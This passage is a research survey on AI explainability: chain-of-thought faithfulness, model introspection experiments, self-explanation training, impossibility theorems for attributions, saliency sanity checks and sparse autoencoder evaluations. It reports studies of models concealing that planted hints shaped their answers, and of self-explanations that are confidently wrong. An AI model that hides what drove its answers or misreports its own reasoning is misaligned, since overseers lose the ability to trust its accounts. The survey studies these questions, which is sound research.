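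Hase and Potts found direct evidence that a model can learn to disclose a hint's influence without its explanations becoming much more useful for predicting its other answers. They trained models to write chains of thought from which another model could predict their answers to altered questions. The predictor's score rose by 35 points when the alteration removed a planted hint, but its accuracy rose by only two points when the alteration was an ordinary one, such as asking about a different substance. The training didn't carry over to hints that argued against an answer instead of for one. Its aim was to make models disclose that they were following hints, not to stop them from doing so.

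### Does prediction establish faithfulness?

A simulatability gain shows that an explanation carries some information about a model, but it is much weaker evidence that the explanation describes how the model reached its answer. A model could reach an answer by a shortcut and still give the right reasons for it, just as it could write correct steps for 17 × 6 without using them. The success of outside explanations also shows that generally sensible reasons can help an observer predict a model's answers, even when the model didn't supply them. The 2–4 point advantage of self-explanations is therefore more relevant to faithfulness than the full 11–37% gain.

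Researchers can test faithfulness more directly if they choose the reasons for a model's decisions themselves. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models then reported the weights accurately. Nobody could have guessed random weights from the question, so the reports must have reflected something the models had learned about their own decisions. Plunkett and colleagues noted that the models might have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing a decision as they made it.

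### Can models observe their own states?

Lindsey tested whether Claude models can observe their own internal states. He required a self-report to be accurate, to depend on the internal state it describes, and not to be inferred from the model's own earlier output. The report also had to come from an internal representation of that state, such as "a thought about love", rather than just an impulse to write "love". He had only indirect evidence that this last condition was met.

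To control the state, he injected concepts into the models' activations. For example, he recorded the activations for a text in capital letters, subtracted those for a control text, and added the difference while the model answered a question. The prompt said that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether the model noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

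In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about the word, the model described it as an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that word, the model described it as intended. This second answer depended on the model's earlier activations, as privileged access requires, but it was false because Lindsey had inserted the word.

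Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable, and how often it appears depends heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. An auditor who asked without the document would have concluded that the model couldn't do this at all.

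Singh and colleagues doubt that such models are specifically detecting changes to their activations. They added a third kind of trial, in which they used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept but did not change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B distinguished injections from normal trials, as the Claude models had, but they also labelled many of the new trials as injections. When the options were a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "neither". The models may only have been detecting that something was odd. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude model that Lindsey had used, because it isn't available outside Anthropic.

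This objection is weaker when a model also names the concept, since a general sense of oddness wouldn't be enough to identify it. But adding a concept to the activations makes related words more likely anyway, so the right name could come from the kind of impulse Lindsey wants to exclude.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned from examples to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well as the models. The task therefore didn't require access to internal states.

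### Training models to describe themselves

Researchers can try to train models to explain themselves better, however well they do so without such training. For some questions about a model's behavior, the right answers are easy to collect. For example, a researcher can find out whether a hint changed a model's answer by removing the hint and asking again.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer this question and a harder one about its internals. For the harder question, they replaced some of the model's activations for "Paris is the capital of" with its activations for "Rome is the capital of". The model had to predict whether its output would change, and to what. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same questions about Qwen.

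| Who explains Qwen3-8B | Effect of removing a hint, exactly right | Effect of replacing activations, exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The bottom row is a reason for caution about relying on an ordinary model's account of itself. Li and colleagues see the gap between the first two rows as evidence of privileged access. For hints, however, Qwen may have an advantage simply because it can work out its own answer to the question without the hint, while Llama has to learn Qwen's answers, including its mistakes. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier experiment, in which a model may have predicted its own behaviour by simulating its usual calculation. Such predictions could still be useful to an auditor, but the model doesn't need to observe its own reasoning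 to make them.

Another difficulty is that training can change the behaviour the model is learning to explain. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models on explanations of their original behaviour and penalised drift from it, but some drift remained. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations of how a hint affected an answer, the trained model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time, although it had been trained only on explanations of the old. Changes to the activations that altered the model's answers also tended to alter its explanations in the same direction (a correlation of 0.89). Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better, and the correlation was 0.53.

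Because hints are a narrow subject, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on odd behaviour collected from ordinary use. Each model saw one of its own conversations and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change its behaviour. The training also improved predictions on conversations from a different source and on planted hints, which were not in the training data. But the trained models predicted only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations but was predicting another model's behaviour. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on each other's behaviour, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so there was no sign that either model had privileged access to its own workings.

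Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write full explanations of their behaviour, which would be more useful than yes-or-no predictions. When other models used these explanations to predict the effects of edits, weak predictors improved but strong ones got worse, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

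## The case that complex models cannot be usefully explained

Sceptics expect any attempt to explain a complex model to produce confident explanations that are often wrong. They argue that people can only use a short explanation, which must leave out most of the model, and that the missing part may behave in ways nobody could guess from the explanation. Some sceptics have turned this argument into theorems. Others, mostly in medicine, think that testing how well a model performs protects people better than explaining its predictions.

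### What an explanation rules out

The broadest theorems are those of Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They ask what someone learns about a model from a local explanation, and answer in three steps:

1. Start with every function that the model could be, given what the user already knows. This might be all differentiable functions, or all decision trees of depth three or less.
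2. Keep only the functions that give the same output as the model for the input in question.
3. Of these, keep only the functions that would also get the same explanation.

If the third step removes nothing, the explanation is trivial. An "explanation" that just repeats the output is perfectly faithful but trivial. A plausible story that someone writes without looking at the model is also trivial.

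Removing a few functions isn't enough, because those that remain might still do almost anything on other inputs. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if the third step leaves a less complex set of functions. They measure this by Rademacher complexity, which is a set's ability to fit random labels. To calculate it, pick n random inputs and toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Then find the function in the set whose outputs match the labels best, and average the result over many repetitions:

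R = average of [ max over f of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here σᵢ is the label of input xᵢ. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set of functions that can match any labels has a complexity of 1. A set containing a single function has a complexity of 0, because a fixed function matches coin tosses no better than chance.

A gradient shows how much depends on the starting set. Suppose a model has one input, and at x = 2 its output is 5 and its gradient is 3. A user who knows that the model is linear can work out that it must be 3x − 1. But suppose she knows only that it stays very close to some straight line. Then it could be a function like this one:

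f(x) = 3x − 1 − 0.01 sin(1000(x − 2))

This function also equals 5 at x = 2 and stays within 0.01 of the same line, but a negligible ripple makes its gradient there −7, which reverses the sign of the explanation.

If the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one point puts almost no limit on its behavior a short distance away. For any finite set of other inputs, labeled by coin toss, some differentiable function fits those labels and still has the right output and gradient at the first point. The gradient is therefore uninformative for every model in this class, including ordinary ones.

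### Which explanations pass the test

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP, counterfactuals and anchors. An anchor consists of a rule, such as "over 50 with cholesterol above 240", and the share of matching cases that get the same decision as the case being explained.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the user knows the model is |
|---|---|---|
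| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function whose slope is limited and changes only gradually |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | a tree, even of unlimited depth |
| Some counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
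| The closest counterfactual | | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The SHAP result is surprising, since SHAP, unlike a gradient, uses outputs from across the data. It holds because the SHAP values for one input depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the original. A deep enough tree can keep these fixed and change its outputs for all other inputs. The result holds even for additive models, whose parts SHAP recovers, if their curves can be arbitrarily jagged, because the height of the age curve at 60 then doesn't restrict its height at 61.

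Two kinds of explanation pass the test for complex models because they describe a whole region of inputs. An anchor is a rule, and if it has no exceptions, everyone who satisfies it gets the same decision. The closest counterfactual shows that no smaller change would alter the decision. If a bank advised an applicant to raise her balance to $14,000 and guaranteed that this was the closest counterfactual, she would know that any smaller change would fail, but not that $15,000 would succeed. In practice, programs search for a nearby counterfactual and can't guarantee that it is the closest.

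Gradients also become informative if the model's slope is limited and the provider certifies that the gradient changes only slowly within some distance of the input, but limiting the slope alone is not enough.

Someone would have to check such certificates. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) had already warned about providers whose interests conflict with those of the people receiving the explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies outsiders who pool a model's decisions and explanations to look for inconsistencies, and proves bounds on how many queries they need. The theorems of Günther and colleagues apply even when no one is dishonest, as when a developer debugs her own model.

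The paper has also had a blunter title, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. That title goes further than the theorems, because explanations of complex functions can be informative if they come with guarantees about a region. Günther and colleagues still find it hard to imagine that current local methods are suitable for audits, regulation or high-risk uses unless a developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation stable.

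### Attributions and small changes

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a user can predict from an attribution what will happen if one feature changes slightly. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output minus the average output at the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

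Suppose two lenders score applicants only by how many credit cards they have. The first gives one point for each card. The second gives three points for the first card and takes one off for each further card. An applicant with two cards scores 2 with either lender. If the baseline is an applicant with no cards, who scores 0, a complete method must attribute +2 to the cards for both lenders. But a third card would raise the two-card applicant's score to 3 with the first lender and lower it to 1 with the second.

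Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can always happen if the possible models are varied enough. For any behaviour near an input and any attribution, some model has both. The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the possible models include functions that behave as required near the input and consist of a few straight pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks meet the second assumption.

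As a result, no rule for interpreting attributions can guarantee better results than guessing. If a rule has at least an 80% chance of flagging any model whose output changes with a certain feature, it also has at least an 80% chance of flagging some model that ignores small changes in that feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers used such a rule, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's result.

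Such failures might be rare in real models, so they also tested ordinary networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks for each dataset, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. The image results are less worrying than they seem, because the tests were about single pixels, which users rarely ask about.

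The paper's remedy is to run the model on the changed inputs and check the output. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a 5% change in the features' values can move the output by more than 1%. The test succeeds over 90% of the time and gives no false alarms, provided the model's slope is limited. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method won't work for every question about a large model.

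A precise question may therefore be answerable even for a complex model. The theorem is a strong objection to reading a SHAP value as the effect of changing a feature.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that attributions to groups of features can succeed. For example, in the lender's function 2a + b + 4ab, a group attribution could credit the 4 shared points to the job and the savings together.

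### How far the theorems reach

The results of Günther and colleagues hold for every model in a class, but their measure of complexity depends on the worst case. It uses whichever function best matches the random labels, so a set remains complex as long as it contains contrived functions that can match any labels. Training may never produce such functions. A user who knew which functions training does produce could start with a smaller class, and the same explanation might then be informative. However, it is difficult to describe that class precisely enough to prove anything about it.

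An explanation can also be informative without being useful. Any reduction in complexity counts as informative, however small, so the positive results don't show that a gradient of a smooth function would help anyone. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient, though even "necessary" seems too strong for some purposes. A counterfactual found by search is a true statement about one other input, which is too little to affect the measure. But it is all a refused applicant needs to know if she can make exactly that change and nothing else about her changes.

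*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reports the argument, made by defenders of explanation, that a simplified account of a model can be a genuine explanation, just as the ideal gas law can explain how real gases behave despite being a simplification. The comparison is fair, but engineers know the pressures and temperatures at which the gas law works well. Most explanations of models come without comparable information about when they are accurate.

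### Smoother networks

Developers can train networks to come closer to meeting the conditions under which gradients are informative. Günther and colleagues cite accurate image classifiers with low curvature, which means their gradients change gradually. They add that such classifiers can still be quite complex, and leave open how low the curvature must be for a practical explanation.

Other evidence comes from robust networks, which are trained to give stable outputs on noisy inputs. Their gradients tend to highlight the parts of an image that people consider relevant, which is much less true of ordinary networks. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attribute this to how networks behave away from real data. Real images are a tiny fraction of possible pixel combinations, and a network can be accurate on them while behaving erratically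 on the rest.

Two inputs are enough to show the effect. Suppose they are always equal in real data, and compare these models:

f = x₁ + x₂

g = 5x₁ − 3x₂

Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in real data. The models f = x₁ + x₂ and g = 5x₁ − 3x₂ then give the same outputs, so no test on real data can distinguish them. But the gradient of f is (1, 1), while the gradient of g is (5, −3), which makes x₂ seem to count against the outcome. If noise raises x₁ by 0.1 and lowers x₂ by 0.1, f stays the same while g rises by 0.8. Training for robustness therefore favours f, the model with the more sensible gradient.

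Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for very small noise, a model is insensitive to changes away from the data if and only if its gradients point along the data. They also examined image networks made robust in three different ways, and found that the less sensitive a network was to changes away from the data, the more its gradients tended to resemble those of a model that generates images. But a network can be too robust, and how robust it is affects both its accuracy and how readable its gradients are.

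A readable gradient is plausible, but that doesn't make it more faithful, since (5, −3) is just as faithful to g as (1, 1) is to f. Robust training improves explanations by changing the model, much as Rudin recommends, but nobody can read the resulting network directly. The experiments don't establish that robust networks meet the curvature condition. They also concern image classifiers, so they offer little reassurance about language models.

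### Internal features and words

Günther and colleagues don't analyse explanations of a network's internals, but their test is easy to apply informally to such explanations. A complete list of the parameters leaves only one possible function, so it is as informative as an explanation can be, but unusable. A shorter explanation is useful only if it describes many inputs at once. The bracket circuit in OpenAI's weight-sparse models did this, because researchers could use it to predict that very long lists would cause errors. An attribution graph is more like a gradient, because the graph for the Dallas prompt may not hold for other prompts.

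Words can also describe a region of inputs. If the statement "I diagnose heart disease in anyone over 60 with chest pain" were true of the model, it would work like an anchor without exceptions. But a language model can write such a sentence whether or not it is true.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured something close to informativeness on real models and found that self-explanations helped observers predict the models' behavior. This is consistent with the theorems, which rule out a guarantee for arbitrary functions. The functions in these experiments were not arbitrary, and the observers already had some idea of how a language model would judge a patient or a loan.

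### Validation in place of explanation

Even an informative explanation might not be what patients need. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, accept that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour but dispute that they help with decisions about individual patients. A doctor who sees a highlighted area on a scan cannot tell whether the network used it for the reason she has in mind, so she has to rely on intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues instead want developers to validate models rigorously on new patients, both from the original hospitals and from elsewhere, and caution against requiring explanations.

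*“Just” accuracy?* sets out the philosopher Alex London's argument that doctors often can't say why a treatment works, and that accuracy supported by evidence matters most in an AI system. In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen make a legal case against the growing consensus that AI must be explainable. They argue that current explanation methods often don't meet the standards a legal requirement should satisfy.

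A good accuracy score is not enough to validate a model, however. *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021) describes software that American clinics widely used from the 1990s to help find breast cancer on X-rays. It did well in preclinical tests but didn't benefit patients and may have harmed some. A randomised trial would measure the effect on patients directly, but trials are slow and expensive, and US regulators had let companies sell low- and medium-risk systems without them. Oakden-Rayner also recommends audits that look for groups of patients on whom a model fails. An audit of a hip fracture detector, for example, identified a risk of false alarms in patients with deformed thigh bones.

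Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that hospitals can both validate a model thoroughly and explain it. Trials have weaknesses, such as unrepresentative patients and results that soon go out of date, and explanations could help developers discard implausible models before a trial begins. Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison with drugs. They point out that only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because its users need to understand how it can fail.

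They think the objection about individual patients applies mainly to images. A pixel means nothing by itself, but if an explanation picks out a patient's glucose level and body mass index, a doctor can judge whether they are sensible grounds for the prediction. This is a good distinction, but it has limits. The chest-pain codes in the heart disease data also seemed to have a clear meaning, yet they were reversed.

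The same data are also evidence against relying on validation alone. An auditor had good reason to suspect the reversed codes after seeing the classifier's weights, but could not have discovered them from its accuracy. However, Ghassemi and colleagues don't object to explanations that describe the whole model, as those weights do.

*“Just” accuracy?* replies to London differently, arguing that fairness requires an explanation when an AI system helps to allocate scarce medical resources. Validation can't meet this requirement, because a patient whom a hospital turns down may want to know why even if the system is highly accurate. An unfaithful explanation wouldn't meet it either.

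The two sides are closer on medical practice than their titles suggest. Cinà and colleagues agree that validation is essential, and concede that explanation methods may not yet be mature enough for guidelines to require them. The two sides still disagree about whether a doctor should see an explanation beside each prediction. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. A clinical trial, which is the sceptics' own standard, would settle the question for a given system if it compared predictions shown with explanations to predictions shown alone.

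## Do explanations depend on what the model has learned?

A developer can rule out some explanations quickly, without a clinical trial. She replaces the model's learned parameters with random numbers and runs the explanation procedure again. The randomized model has learned nothing, so if its explanation looks the same as the original, the original probably didn't describe anything the model learned in training.

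A readable model cannot fail this test, because its explanation consists of the numbers that the developer has replaced. Self-explanations pass trivially, because a language model with random weights writes gibberish. The nearest useful equivalent for them is the comparison by Mayne and colleagues, in which explanations by unrelated models improved predictions about 90% as much as the model's own. The test matters most for feature attributions and internal features, and several popular methods have done badly on it.

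### Randomized image classifiers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two versions of the test for saliency maps, which display an image's feature attributions as a picture. For one version, they took Inception v3, a standard network for recognizing objects in photographs, and randomized its weights in 17 steps, from the output back to the input. After each step, they compared the new map with the original. They also randomized each layer on its own, with similar results.

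For the other version, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of small image datasets, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label 2. They then trained networks to memorise over 95% of the shuffled labels, which taught the networks nothing about what a 7 looks like. They give the medical example that if an explanation stays the same when a model is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

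The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both versions. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values as it works back through the network, which produces cleaner pictures. It did much worse, because its maps of photographs stayed practically the same even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM heat map, had the same problem. With shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit.

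Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. The two looked very similar. An outline of a bird is a plausible explanation for the answer "bird", because people would look at the same lines to recognise one, but it is not a faithful explanation.

Edges can appear in a gradient map because of the network's architecture alone. In a one-layer convolutional network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the units around it are active. Where brightness is uniform, the pattern of active units is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is the same too. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient, even if the weights are random.

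### Integrated gradients

The result for integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. After they randomized many of the layers, the bird was still visible, and the maps still scored as similar to the original on measures that ignored the signs of the attributions. When they included the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

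Four pixels are enough to show how this happens. Suppose their brightness is (0, 0, 0.9, 0.8), where the last two belong to a white digit on a black background. For a linear model and a black baseline, each pixel's attribution is its weight times its brightness:

trained weights (0.5, −0.3, 2, −1) → attributions (0, 0, 1.8, −0.8)

random weights (−1, 2, −1.5, 1) → attributions (0, 0, −1.35, 0.8)

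Both maps are blank on the background and strong on the digit, so they look alike if the display shows the size of each attribution without its sign. But the third pixel counts for the answer in the trained model and against it in the random one. The attributions are correct for both models. Judging the maps by eye would be a mistake, because the viewer mostly sees the digit itself.

### Other images, text and object detectors

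Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the images used in the test may be why a map changes little when the network is randomized. If a handwritten digit is the only thing in an image, a map of a random network that responds to any visible shape will highlight the digit. So would a correct map of the trained network, which means the similarity between the two maps can't be used to judge the method.

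They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from an untrained network's. In one, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name whichever object came from a particular list of five. For the trained network, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso. For an untrained network, both methods highlighted both photographs. Both methods also passed tests with images that combined digits with rectangles or circles.

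So Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to rank methods. They showed example pictures rather than measuring a success rate, although they did know which object each map should highlight. Someone using Guided Backpropagation on ordinary photographs still can't tell from a sensible-looking map whether the network has learned anything.

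Results for text are more favourable to integrated gradients. The method multiplies an average gradient by the input's distance from the baseline, and *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of this multiplication. Without it, randomizing a few layers made the maps for Inception look random. For BERT, a language model further trained to classify sentences as positive or negative, randomizing just the top layer changed the attributions, with or without the multiplication.

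The difference arises because BERT receives each word as hundreds of numbers, and the word's attribution is a sum over all of them. Positive and negative terms largely cancel, which removes the input's own pattern. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used only about ten examples of each kind, but their advice to compare attributions computed with and without the multiplication is easy to follow.

The model's design matters as well. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested three networks that locate objects in photographs. They judged by eye how far the maps changed, using six criteria and 15 images:

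| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The highest possible score is 7. The choice of detector affected the scores more than the choice of method did. Guided Backpropagation got its top score on EfficientDet-D0 because it is equivalent to the plain gradient there. The two methods differ only at units that output zero for every negative input, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. The scores are subjective, but they are a good reason to name the network when calling a method sound or unsound.

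### How much a pass is worth

A method can easily pass a randomization test without explaining anything. For example, a program that used a model's weights only to seed a random number generator, and presented the resulting numbers as attributions, would pass because any change to the weights would change its output completely. The plain gradient passed the tests of Adebayo and colleagues, yet the theorems of Günther and colleagues show that it may reveal almost nothing about how a model behaves a short distance from the input. A faithful explanation must depend on the model's parameters in the right way, and passing the test shows only that it depends on them.

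A failure is more informative than a pass, but only if the trained and random models should have different explanations for the input. They might not for Yona and Greenfeld's digits.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers have mostly compared the scores of SAEs on trained and random networks, since nobody expects the latents of two different networks to match one by one. If the latents of a random network are as easy to label as those of a trained one, a good label is weak evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned.

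In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the activations of each model and of several randomized copies. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word at the input, while others had random embeddings too. They then scored automatic labels for 100 latents from each SAE.

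For the largest of these models, the scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped. Heap and colleagues also included a control in which a word got new random numbers every time it occurred, so the network could not recognise it. Labels for the control scored close to chance. The labelling test can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but a random network still has some.

One reason is that a random network still responds to a word in the same way each time it appears. In an untrained copy of Pythia, one latent was active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, training equipment or running shoes. Such a latent is easy to label. Random weights can also preserve superposition. If the activation for a text about music in Texas is the sum of a direction for music and a direction for Texas, multiplying it by a random matrix gives the sum of two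 new directions, which an SAE can try to recover as before.

Another measure did distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as it would if latents there represented more abstract concepts. In random networks most latents were still tied to one word or a few. The labelling score evidently didn't capture something that training had produced, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models.

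The overlap doesn't appear in every model either. Earlier researchers found clear differences between trained and random networks for a one-layer language model and for models of chess games. In the Pythia study, the gap was also wider for the smallest models.

In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought the automatic labelling procedure partly explained them. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs, because the procedure scores detecting one word as highly as detecting an abstract idea. But it also implies that high labelling scores, which researchers had used as evidence for SAEs, are not enough.

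### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model trained and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They trained three restricted versions on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B:

- In the version with random directions, every latent's direction stayed at its random starting value.
- In the version with near-random directions, each direction could move, but only up to about 37 degrees from its start.
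- In the version with random triggers, the weights that determine which inputs activate a latent stayed random. The SAE could still learn its directions and how strong a signal each latent needed.

These are the results for one common design, BatchTopK:

| SAE | Share of variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
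| Near-random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random triggers | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing measures how well the single best latent for a concept, such as positive sentiment, classifies texts. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether swapping latents can change one fact about something, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there. On automatic labelling, near-random directions scored 0.88 and fully trained ones scored 0.90.

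Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. The dictionary has 73,728 latents, so almost any concept will match some of them by chance. The editing test looks especially weak, because every version, fully trained or not, scored between 0.48 and 0.53 in a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B.

However, their summary makes the restricted SAEs look somewhat better than they are, because it compares full training with the best restricted version on each measure, and no single version did best on all of them. The version with random directions nearly matched full training on probing but scored about a quarter lower on editing. Across three layers in two language models, full training was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, even though each comparison used only three training runs per version.

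Training can also change the near-random directions considerably. At the 37-degree limit, a direction is 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a direction chosen in training. When Korznikov and colleagues lowered the limit to about 18 degrees, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, so the extra freedom explains only part of the result.

Their synthetic test addresses the question more directly because they built the activations themselves, from 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all among the most common. TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents for each input, recovered 43%.

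When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK found three of the 3,200. A design can therefore rebuild activations fairly well while missing nearly all the directions that produced them, though not every design does. These percentages don't estimate recovery in a real language model, where concepts don't occur independently as they did here. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to Gemma, where restricted TopK SAEs again came close to the fully trained one.

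Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs". They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design also train the three restricted versions and report the gap on each measure.

### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) proposes making such comparisons routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that appeared related to the photographs, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

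Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as an estimate from limited data, which researchers should test against a specific alternative. The simplest alternative is that a random network would have produced an equally good explanation. To test this, a researcher scores the explanation of the real model, randomizes the model B times, repeats the whole analysis on each copy, and counts the copies that score at least as well. If there are k of them, then

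p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

If three of 100 copies do as well as the real model, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Even 20 copies can give a p just below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, so the test need not take much computation.

One study compared linear probes on trained models with probes on 100 random copies of each model. Probes on every layer of BERT detected the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

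They also tested a claim that language models build up a map of the world. A probe on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Using the embeddings alone, it explained about 45% of the variation. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers improved it slightly. Training also set the embeddings, so the model had learned some geography, but its later layers added little. If they had compared the probe only with guessing, they would have attributed the whole result to those layers.

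What the test measures therefore depends on which random copy is used. Randomizing everything tests whether training mattered at all, while keeping the trained embeddings tests whether the layers contributed anything. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to state which alternative they used. They exempt exploratory work that only suggests hypotheses, and Anthropic's researchers mainly use natural language autoencoders for that kind of work.

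They call beating a random network "a low bar" because several incompatible explanations may clear it. In their example, an input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who sets B to 0 finds that the output still equals X and may conclude that A alone determines it. Another who sets A to 0 may conclude the same about B. Both explanations predict the output perfectly, and neither is simpler than the other.

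Different interventions can show which explanation is correct. If the researcher forces A to 1 when X is 0, the output becomes 1, which rules out the explanation that mentions only B, because it predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation that mentions only A, leaving the correct one, which includes both units. Real networks also contain redundant routes. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found both a two-step route to "Austin" and a shortcut. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will show which explanation is correct, so Méloux and colleagues think researchers should report all the explanations that fit the evidence instead of choosing one.

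## Do scores of faithfulness measure faithfulness?

Researchers can't check an explanation against the features a model actually relied on, because nobody knows which ones those are. Most faithfulness scores therefore test a consequence of faithfulness. If an explanation names the features the model relied on, removing them should change the output a lot, and keeping only them should change it little.

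### Removing and keeping features

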